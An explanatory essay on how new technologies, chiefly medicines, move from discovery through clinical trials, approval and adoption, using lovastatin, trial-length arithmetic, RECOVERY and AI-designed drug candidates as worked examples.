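# How fast new technologies reach people: trials, approval, distribution and adoption

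## The stages between a discovery and its widespread use

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a population or an economy. It starts some time after a discovery and often continues for decades. Historians have traced it for electricity and computers, and health researchers for medicines. The record is most complete for medicines because companies must document their trials before they may sell a drug. AI has brought new interest to the subject. Informed people differ by decades about when AI's effects will reach ordinary life, and much of the dispute is about what happens after a machine can do something new.

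### One drug, from mould to prescription

Lovastatin was the first of the statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to reach the market. In 1971, Akira Endo and Masao Kuroda of the Japanese company Sankyo began looking for a microbial substance that would block the enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol. By the end of 1973 they had found one, compactin, and knew its structure. Cheshire and Akbar (2024) recount in *Akira Endo* that Endo and a team at the American company Merck separately isolated lovastatin, a close relative of compactin, in the autumn of 1978, and that each side applied for a patent the next year. At this stage, scientists and their managers decide which ideas to fund.

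Once a drug is tested in people, more parties decide whether the work continues. Junod (2007), the historian of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writes in *Statins* that rumours that compactin had caused cancer in dogs led Merck's Roy Vagelos to stop the trials of lovastatin. In July 1982 Merck supplied lovastatin to university doctors in Oregon and Texas, and the FDA let them treat patients after reviewing the animal data itself. The Oregon patients had very high cholesterol that no existing treatment had lowered.

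In January 1984, doctors who had doubted the benefit of lowering cholesterol began to change their minds, because a different cholesterol-lowering drug had reduced heart attacks and deaths from heart disease by 19% in a trial of 3,806 men. Merck applied in March to run its own trials. MDedge's *Akira Endo, the Father of Statins, Dies* reports that the company also ran long-term studies in dogs and found no tumours.

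The regulator's review was quick by comparison. Merck filed for approval on 14 November 1986 and received it 290 days later, after an outside advisory committee had reviewed the drug, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, in *Mevacor Lovastatin Approval After Ninemonth FDA Review*. It helped that the FDA accepted a fall in LDL ("bad") cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients, here fewer heart attacks. Safety checks continued after the launch. The label recommended yearly eye examinations because an earlier cholesterol drug had caused cataracts, and that advice ended after a follow-up study found none.

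After approval, a drug's use depends on doctors, patients and whoever pays for it. Ma, Sehgal and colleagues (2005), in *National Trends in Statin Use by Coronary Heart Disease Risk Category*, found statins in the records of 9% of US visits by patients with high blood lipids in 1992, five years after approval. The share rose to 49% in 2000, then fell to 36% in 2002. In one large Midwestern health system, only about 60% of adults eligible for statins under guidelines had a prescription in 2017, thirty years after approval, according to *Trends in prevalence of guideline-based use of lipid-lowering therapy*. The share had been the same in 2013.

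### What software skips

A company can decide on its own to release a new program the same afternoon it finishes it. The program usually needs no animal studies, human trials or licence, and there is nothing to manufacture or ship. The remaining stage is adoption, which in lovastatin's case had reached 60% after thirty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguish four things that people often group together as "progress". They use *invention* to mean the development of new AI methods, such as large language models; for technology in general, it is the first working version of a new method or device. *Innovation* is the making of products that people can use. *Adoption* is the decision of one person, team or firm to use the technology, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises. For statins, compactin was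 the invention, Merck's tablet was the innovation, a doctor's first prescription was an adoption, and the rise from 9% of visits to 49% was part of the diffusion.

Instant release shortens the gap between innovation and first adoption. It does much less to speed diffusion, because people still have to change their habits and learn what the product gets wrong. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They also point out that where errors are dangerous, software still goes through testing, or should. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during validation the model had been drawing on the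 diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

Three more terms make the comparison between drugs and software more precise. A *gate* is a point that a technology may not pass until someone has judged it, such as a trial result, a licence or an insurer's decision to pay. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or group, which has varied enormously between technologies over the past two centuries. *Intensity of use* is how much adopters use a technology, not how many people have adopted it. Many people can adopt a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

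*Latency* is the time one item takes to pass through all the steps, and *throughput* is the number of items that come out each year. In a steady system, the number of items inside equals throughput multiplied by latency. If every drug takes 12 years and 50 emerge each year, then, ignoring failures, 600 are in progress. If developers start twice as many each year and the system can handle them, 100 will eventually emerge each year, but the first extra drugs will still take 12 years to arrive.

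### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose that a chemist has the idea for a drug in year 0 and that the drug follows an ordinary timeline. Her company files a patent in year 5, gives the first human dose in year 8 and wins approval in year 16. A doctor first prescribes the drug in routine care in year 17, and by year 28 half of the eligible patients take it.

| Years from… | to approval | to first routine use | to use by half of eligible patients |
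|---|---|---|---|
| the idea | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| the patent | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| the first human dose | 8 | 9 | 20 |

All nine numbers are correct. The longest is three and a half times the shortest, and a researcher could justify reporting any of them as "the time from discovery to patients". The top row is most useful to a funder of basic science, and the bottom row is most useful to a company planning its trials.

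The last column has another problem, because the set of eligible patients changes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 eligible patients take the drug when a new guideline raises the number eligible to 1,300. If none of the newly eligible patients takes it yet, use drops from 50% to 38%, and the date at which half are treated moves into the future again. Something like this has happened to statins. The 2013 American guideline widened eligibility by about 30%, and the 2026 guideline changed the preferred method of calculating a patient's risk. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the effects of the 2026 guideline in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*.

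Real drugs show an even wider spread. In *Timelines of translational science*, McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017) examined 138 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. For each drug, they fitted a growth curve to the number of scientific papers on its target, the molecule in the body on which it acts. They dated the start of research to the point where publication accelerated fastest. For the 102 drugs whose targets fitted the curve, the median time to approval was 36 years from that point and 8 years from the first clinical trial. Earlier studies that measured from a landmark paper found 22 and 25 years.

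### The seventeen years

The dominant estimate in the medical literature is that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for the basis of this estimate and found 23 papers that had measured delays in health research, few of them comparable. Some measured the time from ethics committee approval to publication, while others measured from publication to a clinical guideline, or from a drug's synthesis to its licence. Only one measured the time until use in practice.

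Three of the estimates came to 17 years, but they covered different periods. Balas and Boren (2000) estimated the time from original research to implementation by adding up studies of separate phases. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that this range puts the total between 17 and 23 years. Grant and others (2003) traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of citations and found 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the remaining three. Wratschko (2009) gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Morris and colleagues suspect that the estimates agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, so very long delays are missed.

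The assumed lag between research and its health benefits can greatly affect estimates of the return on research spending. A study of British research on heart disease estimated that the health gains alone returned 9% a year on the money spent, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate rose to 13% with a lag of 10 years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25.

Balas and Boren's paper also contains a calculation of their own, which papers that cite it seldom mention. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) describes the calculation. Across nine areas of care, the use of a proven practice rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a practice would reach half of patients 15.6 years after the landmark study (50 divided by 3.2, assuming a straight line from zero). Getting the evidence into reviews and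 textbooks took 6.3 of those years, and putting it into practice took 9.3. Thomson and colleagues found that 77 of 135 articles citing the paper in 2024 and early 2025 cited it for the 17-year gap.

It is unknown whether the figure still holds. A more recent estimate by Khan and colleagues, in *So what? Elevating the impact of implementation science*, covers five practices in cancer control. The average is 15 years, with a range from 13 for advice to quit smoking to 21 for mammography. In *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to measure one part of the delay properly. For 159 articles on trials of a class of anaemia drugs, they will record how many months passed before each result first informed a published recommendation. They chose articles they knew had been used in a guideline, so the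 sample leaves out results that never were. They also acknowledge that doctors do not always follow guidelines.

### Stages that overlap

Adding up phases also wrongly assumes that each one ends before the next begins. To avoid this, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) proposed, in *How long does biomedical research take*, laying out a treatment's history on parallel tracks (discovery, human research and its review, policy, clinical practice) and marking it with 11 kinds of datable event, such as the first patient recruited or the first guideline issued. A stage then counts towards the total only until the next one starts. In their example of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous swellings of the body's main artery), a community study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the large randomised trial that followed it started in 1989, so the community study counts for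 five years instead of seven.

Measured this way, the stages add up to the total time, with no year counted twice. Three of the seven British cases went through every stage of research. In the table, phase I trials test safety and dose, phase II trials look for early evidence of an effect, and phase III trials try to confirm that effect in large numbers of people.

| Years | Amlodipine (blood pressure) | Olanzapine (schizophrenia) | Aneurysm screening |
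|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to first human research | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Phase I to start of phase II | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Phase II to start of phase III | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of phase III to first research review | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Review to first policy statement | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy statement to implementation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 26 |

Some of the dates are estimates, and "implementation" means the start of a national roll-out in the UK, which for a drug can come well after it has gone on sale. The starting point is also still arbitrary. Olanzapine's 20 years are counted from when the compound was chosen for testing, and Hanney and colleagues put the figure at 28 if the earlier research is included. Treatments with no company backing them could take far longer. Cognitive behavioural therapy took 49 years for depression and 48 for schizophrenia.

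### Useful delay and waiting

In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020), Hanney and several co-authors call some lapse of time between discovery and routine use "inevitable and desirable". Morris and colleagues complain that the literature tends to treat all of these years as waste, and that nobody can tell which lags are worth having until someone measures them in a comparable way.

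Delay is useful when someone is finding out something that could change the decision, and otherwise it is just waiting. Two cholesterol drugs that preceded lovastatin show why useful delay is needed. The FDA approved triparanol in 1959, and the drug came off the market in 1962, after the agency discovered that the company had falsified its laboratory data and left out the cataracts in its rats and dogs. By then, some patients had developed cataracts too. Clofibrate's danger emerged only when a large World Health Organization trial found that patients on the drug died more often than those on a placebo. Doctors can also adopt a treatment without any such check. Morris and colleagues cite the heart drug lidocaine, which was widely used as a preventive treatment for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

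Hanney and colleagues found that some treatments were delayed while they waited for research funding or for a regulator to consider them, and that the English health service had too few therapists trained to deliver the talking treatments it had decided to offer. Sometimes approval is quick and the delay comes afterwards. Zambia's regulator approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days by relying on existing assessments from trusted authorities, according to *Public health round-up*. But when Matendawafa, Richards and colleagues tracked the drug from approval to coverage for *Abstracts From AIDS 2026* (2026), they found licensing agreements for 120 countries and a rollout in only 8 to 12 African ones.

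Useful delay and mere waiting are hardest to tell apart while they are happening. Thomson and colleagues note that researchers have not established the right pace, and that a deliberate pause can leave time to adapt a programme so that it lasts. Merck's halt of lovastatin included both kinds of delay. The dog studies were useful even though they found no tumours, because finding one would have ended the project. The time between the rumour and the start of those studies was waiting that did not help answer the cancer question.

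## Clinical trials and what sets their length

Merck filed for approval of lovastatin two years and eight months after it applied to run its own trials. That is fast by today's standards, in large part because the trials measured cholesterol, which falls within weeks of the first tablets. The same stage can take a decade when a company has to wait for heart attacks to occur or cannot find enough patients with a rare disease.

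### What each phase decides

A phase I trial is usually the first time anyone takes the drug. Doctors give a small dose to a few volunteers, watch them closely, and give the next group a higher dose if nothing alarming happens. They record side effects and measure how quickly the body absorbs and clears the drug. Most volunteers are healthy, though cancer drugs usually go straight to patients because many are too toxic for healthy people. The company then decides whether any dose is safe enough to try in more people. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department, puts the average phase I trial at 51 people.

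Phase II trials enrol an average of 235 patients with the disease. Researchers often split them between several doses of the drug and a placebo and look for an early sign of effect, such as a shrinking tumour. The company then has to decide whether to pay for phase III, which Sertkaya and Berger estimate costs about $89 million, compared with $7 million for phase I. It also has to choose the dose, the kind of patient and the endpoint, and a wrong choice on any of these can cause an effective drug to fail. A smaller share of candidates advances from phase II than from any other phase of human testing.

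Phase III trials aim to confirm that a drug works. Researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that apart from the drug the groups differ only by chance. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what. Trials average 630 patients, ranging from 233 for blood diseases to 1,209 for pain and anaesthesia. Companies run an average of 2.66 phase III trials for each application for approval, partly because regulators have traditionally wanted a second trial to confirm the first. The company submits the results to the regulator, which decides whether it may sell the drug.

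Companies can also merge phases. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* (Odouard, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists the trial dates of 13 biologics (drugs made in living cells), all for rare and serious conditions. For seven of the 13, at least two phases started together as a single trial. The company behind tagraxofusp, a drug for a rare blood cancer, started all three phases at once in September 2014 and received approval in December 2018.

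### Eight years or ten

The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials for drug makers, publishes a yearly figure for the time from the start of phase I to approval. Its 2026 report gives 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), by IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* (Nuijten and van Gelder, 2026) cites a total of 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020, made up of 2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for the regulator's review.

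Studies that follow individual approved drugs find shorter development times. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, also at IQVIA, found about 8 years for more recent drugs. For orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* (Demirci, Knicley and Fiorentino, 2024) found 7.2 years.

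| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it covers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Clinical Trials (IQVIA Institute data) | phase I | approval | development programmes, 2025 | 10 |
| Nuijten and van Gelder | phase I | approval | 2011–2020 | 10.5 |
| Brown and colleagues | first human study | US approval | drugs approved 2010–2020 | 8.3 |
| Smith and colleagues | phase I | first approval anywhere | drugs approved 2020–2024, without Covid-19 drugs | about 8 |
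| Demirci and colleagues | first trial | first application in the US or EU | orphan drugs approved 2020–2023 | 7.2 |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from when each study stops measuring. Smith and colleagues measure up to a drug's first approval anywhere in the world and count each drug once. The IQVIA Institute counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so the same drug may enter its figures more than once. Smith and colleagues also contrast their method with pooled averages, which can add the average length of phase I for one set of drugs to the average length of phase III for another, including drugs that later failed. The total may not match the time any real drug took.

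Estimates of development time also depend on which drugs and records a study uses. Demirci and colleagues note that their 7.2 years is well below the 10.6 years that Brown's group found for orphan drugs approved in the 2010s, and they interpret this as a shortening of development. Part of the difference arises because they stop counting at the application for approval, but the FDA's median review of these drugs took 244 days, which explains only about eight months of a gap of more than three years. They also warn that their database may lack some of the earliest human studies, which would make development look shorter than it was.

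IQVIA's yearly swings also call for some caution, because its figures can change between editions. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) gave 9.3 years for 2024, but the next edition lowered this to 8.9. The rise to 10 years in 2025 could also be revised up or down.

Development times vary widely around these averages. The lung cancer drug osimertinib went from its first human dose to approval in 984 days, while some drugs in Brown and colleagues' sample took more than 20 years. Experience seems to shorten the process. Vertex's fourth cystic fibrosis drug took 1,043 days, while each of its earlier ones took more than 2,000.

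A single trial is much shorter than the phase it belongs to. Its length is made up of start-up, recruitment and follow-up. Cho, Xu and colleagues (2025) compiled 90,366 trials in *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models*. The median length was 7.5 months in phase I, 23.3 in phase II and 22.5 in phase III. These medians add up to 4.4 years, and the means add up to 6.4. The three phases in Nuijten and van Gelder's breakdown add up to 9.2 years. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but extra trials and the gaps between them seem to add several years.

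### Opening hospitals and finding patients

Before a trial can start, the company writes a protocol, which sets out who may join and what the staff will do to them. Regulators and ethics committees have to approve it, usually separately in each country. Each hospital then negotiates its own contract and budget, trains its staff and receives supplies of the drug.

*Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years* reports how long trials took to start at one French research centre. Company trials took an average of 4.6 months to open after ethics approval, and another 4.0 months to enrol the centre's first participant. For trials run by public institutions, the averages were 8.4 and 4.6 months. About a quarter of the company trials closed before the centre enrolled anyone.

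Recruitment time is the number of patients a trial needs divided by the rate at which hospitals enrol them. If a trial needs 630 patients and has 60 hospitals, each enrolling one patient every six weeks, recruitment takes about 15 months. This is close to the enrolment times O'Dwyer reports, which were 14.9 months in 2024 and 16.3 in 2025. Adding hospitals speeds up recruitment, but each new one needs its own start-up period, and some will enrol no one.

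The 2025 rise came from a change in the mix of trials, not from hospitals getting slower at finding patients. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), cancer trials enrolled faster than before, but they take longer to fill than most trials and made up a larger share of those that finished enrolling.

Small trials can be slow to fill. Brown and colleagues estimated that orphan status, which is given to drugs for rare diseases, added 1.5 years to a drug's development after allowing for other factors. Trials of these drugs need fewer patients, but the patients are scattered and hard to identify, and doctors may not know enough about how the disease progresses to choose an endpoint.

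### Waiting for events

Many trials of drugs for heart disease and cancer are event-driven. The company decides in advance how many heart attacks, deaths or other events it needs across both groups, and the main analysis happens once that many have occurred. If patients stay healthier than expected, the trial takes longer.

The number needed depends on the hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones. An HR of 0.8 means that the drug prevents a fifth of events. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

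events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

Statisticians work with the logarithm of the HR, which is zero when the drug does nothing. With *d* events split about evenly, the standard error of that logarithm (its typical chance error) is about 2/√*d*. To keep the risk of a false positive at 5%, researchers accept a result only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A drug whose true effect is exactly that size would miss the threshold half the time. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of detecting it, called the trial's power, rises to 80%. The true effect must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × 2/√*d*, and solving for *d* gives the formula.

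For a hazard ratio of 0.8, the logarithm is −0.223 and its square is 0.0498, so the trial needs 4 × 7.84 / 0.0498, or about 630 events. If 2% of untreated patients have an event each year, the treated rate is 1.6% and the average is 1.8%. Collecting 630 events then takes 630 / 0.018 = 35,000 patient-years, for example 10,000 patients followed for three and a half years.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patient-years | Average follow-up with 10,000 patients |
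|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 4,400 | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 247 | 14,500 | 17 months |
| 0.8 | 630 | 35,000 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 2,825 | 149,000 | 15 years |

A modest effect therefore takes a long time to prove, even in a well-run trial. The cholesterol trial that changed doctors' minds in 1984 followed men for an average of 7.4 years and recorded 342 heart attacks and heart deaths. The formula gives about 700 as the number needed to detect the 19% reduction it found. The result was only just statistically significant, and critics objected that the investigators had used a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach.

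A trial lasts longer than its average follow-up because patients do not all join on the same day. If the 10,000 patients join evenly over two years, the average patient starts a year in, and the trial takes four and a half years. If twice as many hospitals recruited 20,000 patients in the same two years, the trial would take two years and nine months. But at Sertkaya and Berger's average of about $53,000 per phase III patient, the extra 10,000 patients would cost more than half a billion dollars. Adding patients also cannot make a drug act faster, and cholesterol-lowering drugs prevent few heart attacks in the first year of treatment.

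The same arithmetic applies to osteoporosis trials that wait for fractures. It also helps explain why phase III trials in Cho and colleagues' data lasted an average of 58.6 months for cancer and 14.8 months for vaccines.

### Surrogates that held and surrogates that misled

A surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol level, removes most of this wait. Every patient's cholesterol can be measured at the start and again a few weeks later, so a trial of a few hundred people can show within months that a drug lowers it. Such a trial cannot show that lowering cholesterol with this drug prevents heart attacks.

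The FDA approved lovastatin because it lowered cholesterol, a surrogate for heart disease risk, and a later trial confirmed that the drug also reduced coronary events. The trial, reported in 1998, eleven years after approval, followed 6,605 people with ordinary cholesterol levels and no known heart disease for an average of 5.2 years. In that time, 183 people on placebo had a first major coronary event, such as a heart attack, compared with 116 on lovastatin, a reduction of 37%. If the FDA had required this evidence before approval, patients would have waited years longer for an effective drug.

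In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two drugs improved a surrogate measure but increased deaths. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. The FDA approved both in the mid-1980s, and many doctors prescribed them in the belief that they saved lives. The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. After about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

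The extra heartbeats were a sign that a patient was at risk, but suppressing them did not remove the risk, and the drugs themselves could cause fatal heart rhythms. Evidence supporting a surrogate for one kind of drug therefore cannot be safely applied to another. Doctors had already learned this from clofibrate, the earlier cholesterol drug.

Companies still have good reason to use surrogates. The FDA's accelerated approval allows a drug onto the market on the basis of a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, provided the company confirms the benefit later. Brown and colleagues found that accelerated approval was associated with a development time three years shorter. Smith and colleagues describe how Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib went from phase I to approval in about 2.8 years because tumours shrank in roughly 36% of patients. The confirmatory trial then showed only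 a small delay in the cancer's progression and no gain in survival. In December 2023 the FDA declined full approval and asked for another trial, but left the drug on sale.

### Is 45% of the time dead?

IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024) reports that about 45% of the time from phase I to submission is "white space", the industry's term. People who want faster trials often cite this figure but call it "dead time". The share ranged from 13% for rare cancers to 59% for infectious and cardiovascular disease.

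The IQVIA analysts calculated "white space" by subtracting the length of trials from the length of each phase, taking the two figures from different databases. They measured a phase from its start to the start of the next, and a trial from its start to "primary completion", when researchers have collected the data on the main endpoint. White space therefore includes the patients' remaining visits, the checking and analysis of the data, and the preparation of the next trial. If a company runs two phase II trials one after the other, the second may well count as white space too, because the analysts compared the whole phase with the length of a single trial.

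A narrower measure gives a much smaller number. Roland put the intervals between trials at 17 months in total for 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. The 2024 total is 15% of 9.3 years. The intervals grew by three months in 2025.

Other data seem to show no gap between phases. Sertkaya and Berger quote earlier estimates in which the three phases last 33, 38 and 45 months, or 116 in total. But on average the next stage began 20, 30 and 31 months after each phase started, so only 81 months passed. Similarly, the phases for the orphan drugs that Demirci and colleagues studied add up to 13.5 years, but development took 7.2. Demirci and colleagues counted a phase as lasting until its last trial ended, and companies often run small side studies long after the next phase has begun. Whether a study finds gaps or overlaps depends largely on whether it counts a phase as ending with its main trial or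 its last one.

The best evidence of a real gap between phases concerns the step from phase II to phase III. Ken Getz's group at Tufts University studied drugs approved from 2008 to 2018 without an expedited review (*Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2021). The phases overlapped in 18% of programmes. In the rest, the gap averaged 17 months, rising from 12 months in the first half of the period to 21.6 in the second.

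Executives told Getz's group what filled the time, which was partly useful and partly just waiting. One company spent four to five months going back and forth with regulators. Others had collected the wrong phase II data, struggled to agree internally, or had not planned for manufacturing. Phase III should use the version of the drug that the company will sell, and scaling up its production can take months or even years.

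A company can close the gap by preparing phase III before it has the phase II results, but most drugs fail in phase II, and the money spent on preparation would then be wasted. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines took that risk with a great deal of public funding. For most drugs, 45% is best read as an upper limit on what better organisation could save, and the true saving is probably much smaller.

### How RECOVERY went so fast

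In an adaptive trial, researchers can make changes while the trial is running, such as dropping a dose that is not working, under rules they set in advance. Without such rules, someone who checks the data repeatedly and stops at the first good result will find many effects that are not there. In a platform trial, researchers can also add and remove drugs while one shared control group continues.

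RECOVERY, which Peter Horby and Martin Landray led from Oxford, was a platform trial of treatments for patients in hospital with Covid-19. The first patient joined on 19 March 2020, nine days after the team drafted the protocol. By mid-June more than 11,500 patients had joined at over 175 British hospitals. On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of 2,104 patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, against 25.7% of 4,321 on usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those who received dexamethasone died, against 41.4% of those on usual care.

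Follow-up in RECOVERY was short because so many patients were dying. The investigators planned to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths, roughly the effect in the HR 0.8 example. If 20% of patients on usual care die within 28 days, a trial needs about 3,500 patients, each followed for four weeks, to record 630 deaths, instead of 10,000 patients and three and a half years. The investigators wanted more certainty than the formula assumes, so they aimed for 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care.

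They also shortened the other stages of the trial. Hospital staff filled in a short online form, and the team took much of the remaining data from health service records. The trial had few entry criteria, so most patients in the wards could join. Adding a drug required an amendment to the protocol but no new network of hospitals. Sharing a control group also reduced the number of patients needed. Testing four drugs in separate trials of this size would take 24,000 people, compared with 12,000 if the drugs share one control group. The investigators soon showed that hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir did not reduce deaths, and they later found benefits from tocilizumab and baricitinib, two drugs that calm the immune system.

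Much of this is hard to copy. Dexamethasone had been used for decades, so it needed no phase I trial and no new factory. Few diseases kill a fifth of patients in a month, and few countries have a single health service with linked records. But the organisation mattered too, because many trials elsewhere in the same epidemic gave no clear answer. FDA officials estimated that only about 5% of the arms in Covid-19 treatment trials were randomised and large enough to give a usable answer. Roland reports that companies used adaptive, platform or similar designs in 19% of trials in 2024.

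### The floor under trial length

Even a drug with a large and rapid effect has to undergo a minimum amount of safety testing. In 1994, regulators and drug companies from the US, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline, ICH E1, for drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. The guideline calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

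The numbers of patients follow from the side effect rates a trial can rule out. If a side effect affects a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If none of 100 people has a particular serious reaction in a year, researchers can be fairly confident that it would affect fewer than 3% of patients in that time. With 1,500 people, the limit is one in 500.

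Recruiting more patients shortens the wait for events but not the year of exposure. In the earlier example, about five months of average follow-up in 10,000 patients could be enough to show that a drug with an HR of 0.5 works, but the company would still need 100 people who had taken it for twelve months. It can overlap the year of exposure with the large trial by letting patients from early trials stay on the drug, but start-up and the final analysis still add time to that year.

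Regulators ask for more data when they suspect a harm that builds up slowly. They accept less for short treatments and deadly diseases, which is one reason cancer drugs dominate the fastest approvals. The minimum also leaves rare harms undetected. Ruling out a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would take a trial of about 30,000 people, so regulators and companies mostly look for these reactions after the drug is on sale.

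## What AI-designed drugs change about trials

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Drug companies use AI mainly to improve those odds, by choosing better targets and designing better molecules. Better odds would not necessarily make trials shorter. In 2026 Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, made this argument against a suggestion by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that better drugs would cut trials to about a year.

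### The usual odds and the AI odds

Drug trials have long had a high failure rate. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of drugs tested since 1963 and found that between 80% and 91% of those entering phase I failed to win approval. It attributes 77% of the failures to biology, meaning that the drug did not work, did harm, or did not reach the right part of the body in the right amount. The rest failed for commercial or undisclosed reasons. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and the paper uses the figures to argue for replacing it, but its failure rate is in line with other estimates. The most common cause of failure is that the drug does too little for patients, according to *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (Cuffari, 2026).

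Evidence that AI improves a drug's odds of getting through trials comes almost entirely from phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies got through phase I in the latest three-year window. Roland calls this a substantial advantage over programmes without AI at similar companies, but doesn't give the success rate of those programmes. In phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI programmes have finished phase III to compare.

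PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private investment, gives higher figures. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, it puts the success rate for companies built around AI at 80% to 90% in phase I, against an industry average of 40% to 65%, and at 40% in phase II, against 29%. These percentages are based on small numbers. Jayatunga and colleagues, whose counts appear in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase I and 4 of 10 in phase II. PitchBook is probably describing the same drugs, since it also mentions ten completed trials, so the two sources should not count as separate evidence.

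If 21 of 24 drugs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 68% and 97%, a range entirely above the industry average. For 4 of 10 in phase II, the range is 12% to 74%. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about a third of the time, so the phase II advantage may be luck. It may not even exist, since *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical average for phase II at about 40%.

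Even a real advantage in phase I would be little evidence that the drugs work. Software can learn from large numbers of earlier molecules to predict the safety and absorption that phase I measures, but a well-made molecule aimed at the wrong target will still fail in phase II. Bender and colleagues, as reported in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, add that most AI programmes deal with familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Some of the advantage may therefore come from choosing easier projects. Roland's data fit this explanation, because the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule for an already known target.

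### The candidates furthest along

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug as of 18 November 2026. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. In two phase III trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

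Approval would reveal little about AI-designed drugs, because people disagree about whether AI designed this one. BioSpace describes it as "designed with AI". Nimbus, which discovered it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physics-based simulations and machine learning. Its head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

Rentosertib has a better claim to being called AI-designed. Software at Insilico Medicine identified TNIK, a protein that nobody had linked to lung scarring, and then generated a molecule to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, going from finding the target to naming a candidate for animal safety studies took about 18 months. After a phase I trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a phase IIa trial in 71 Chinese patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis,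 an incurable disease that progressively scars the lungs.

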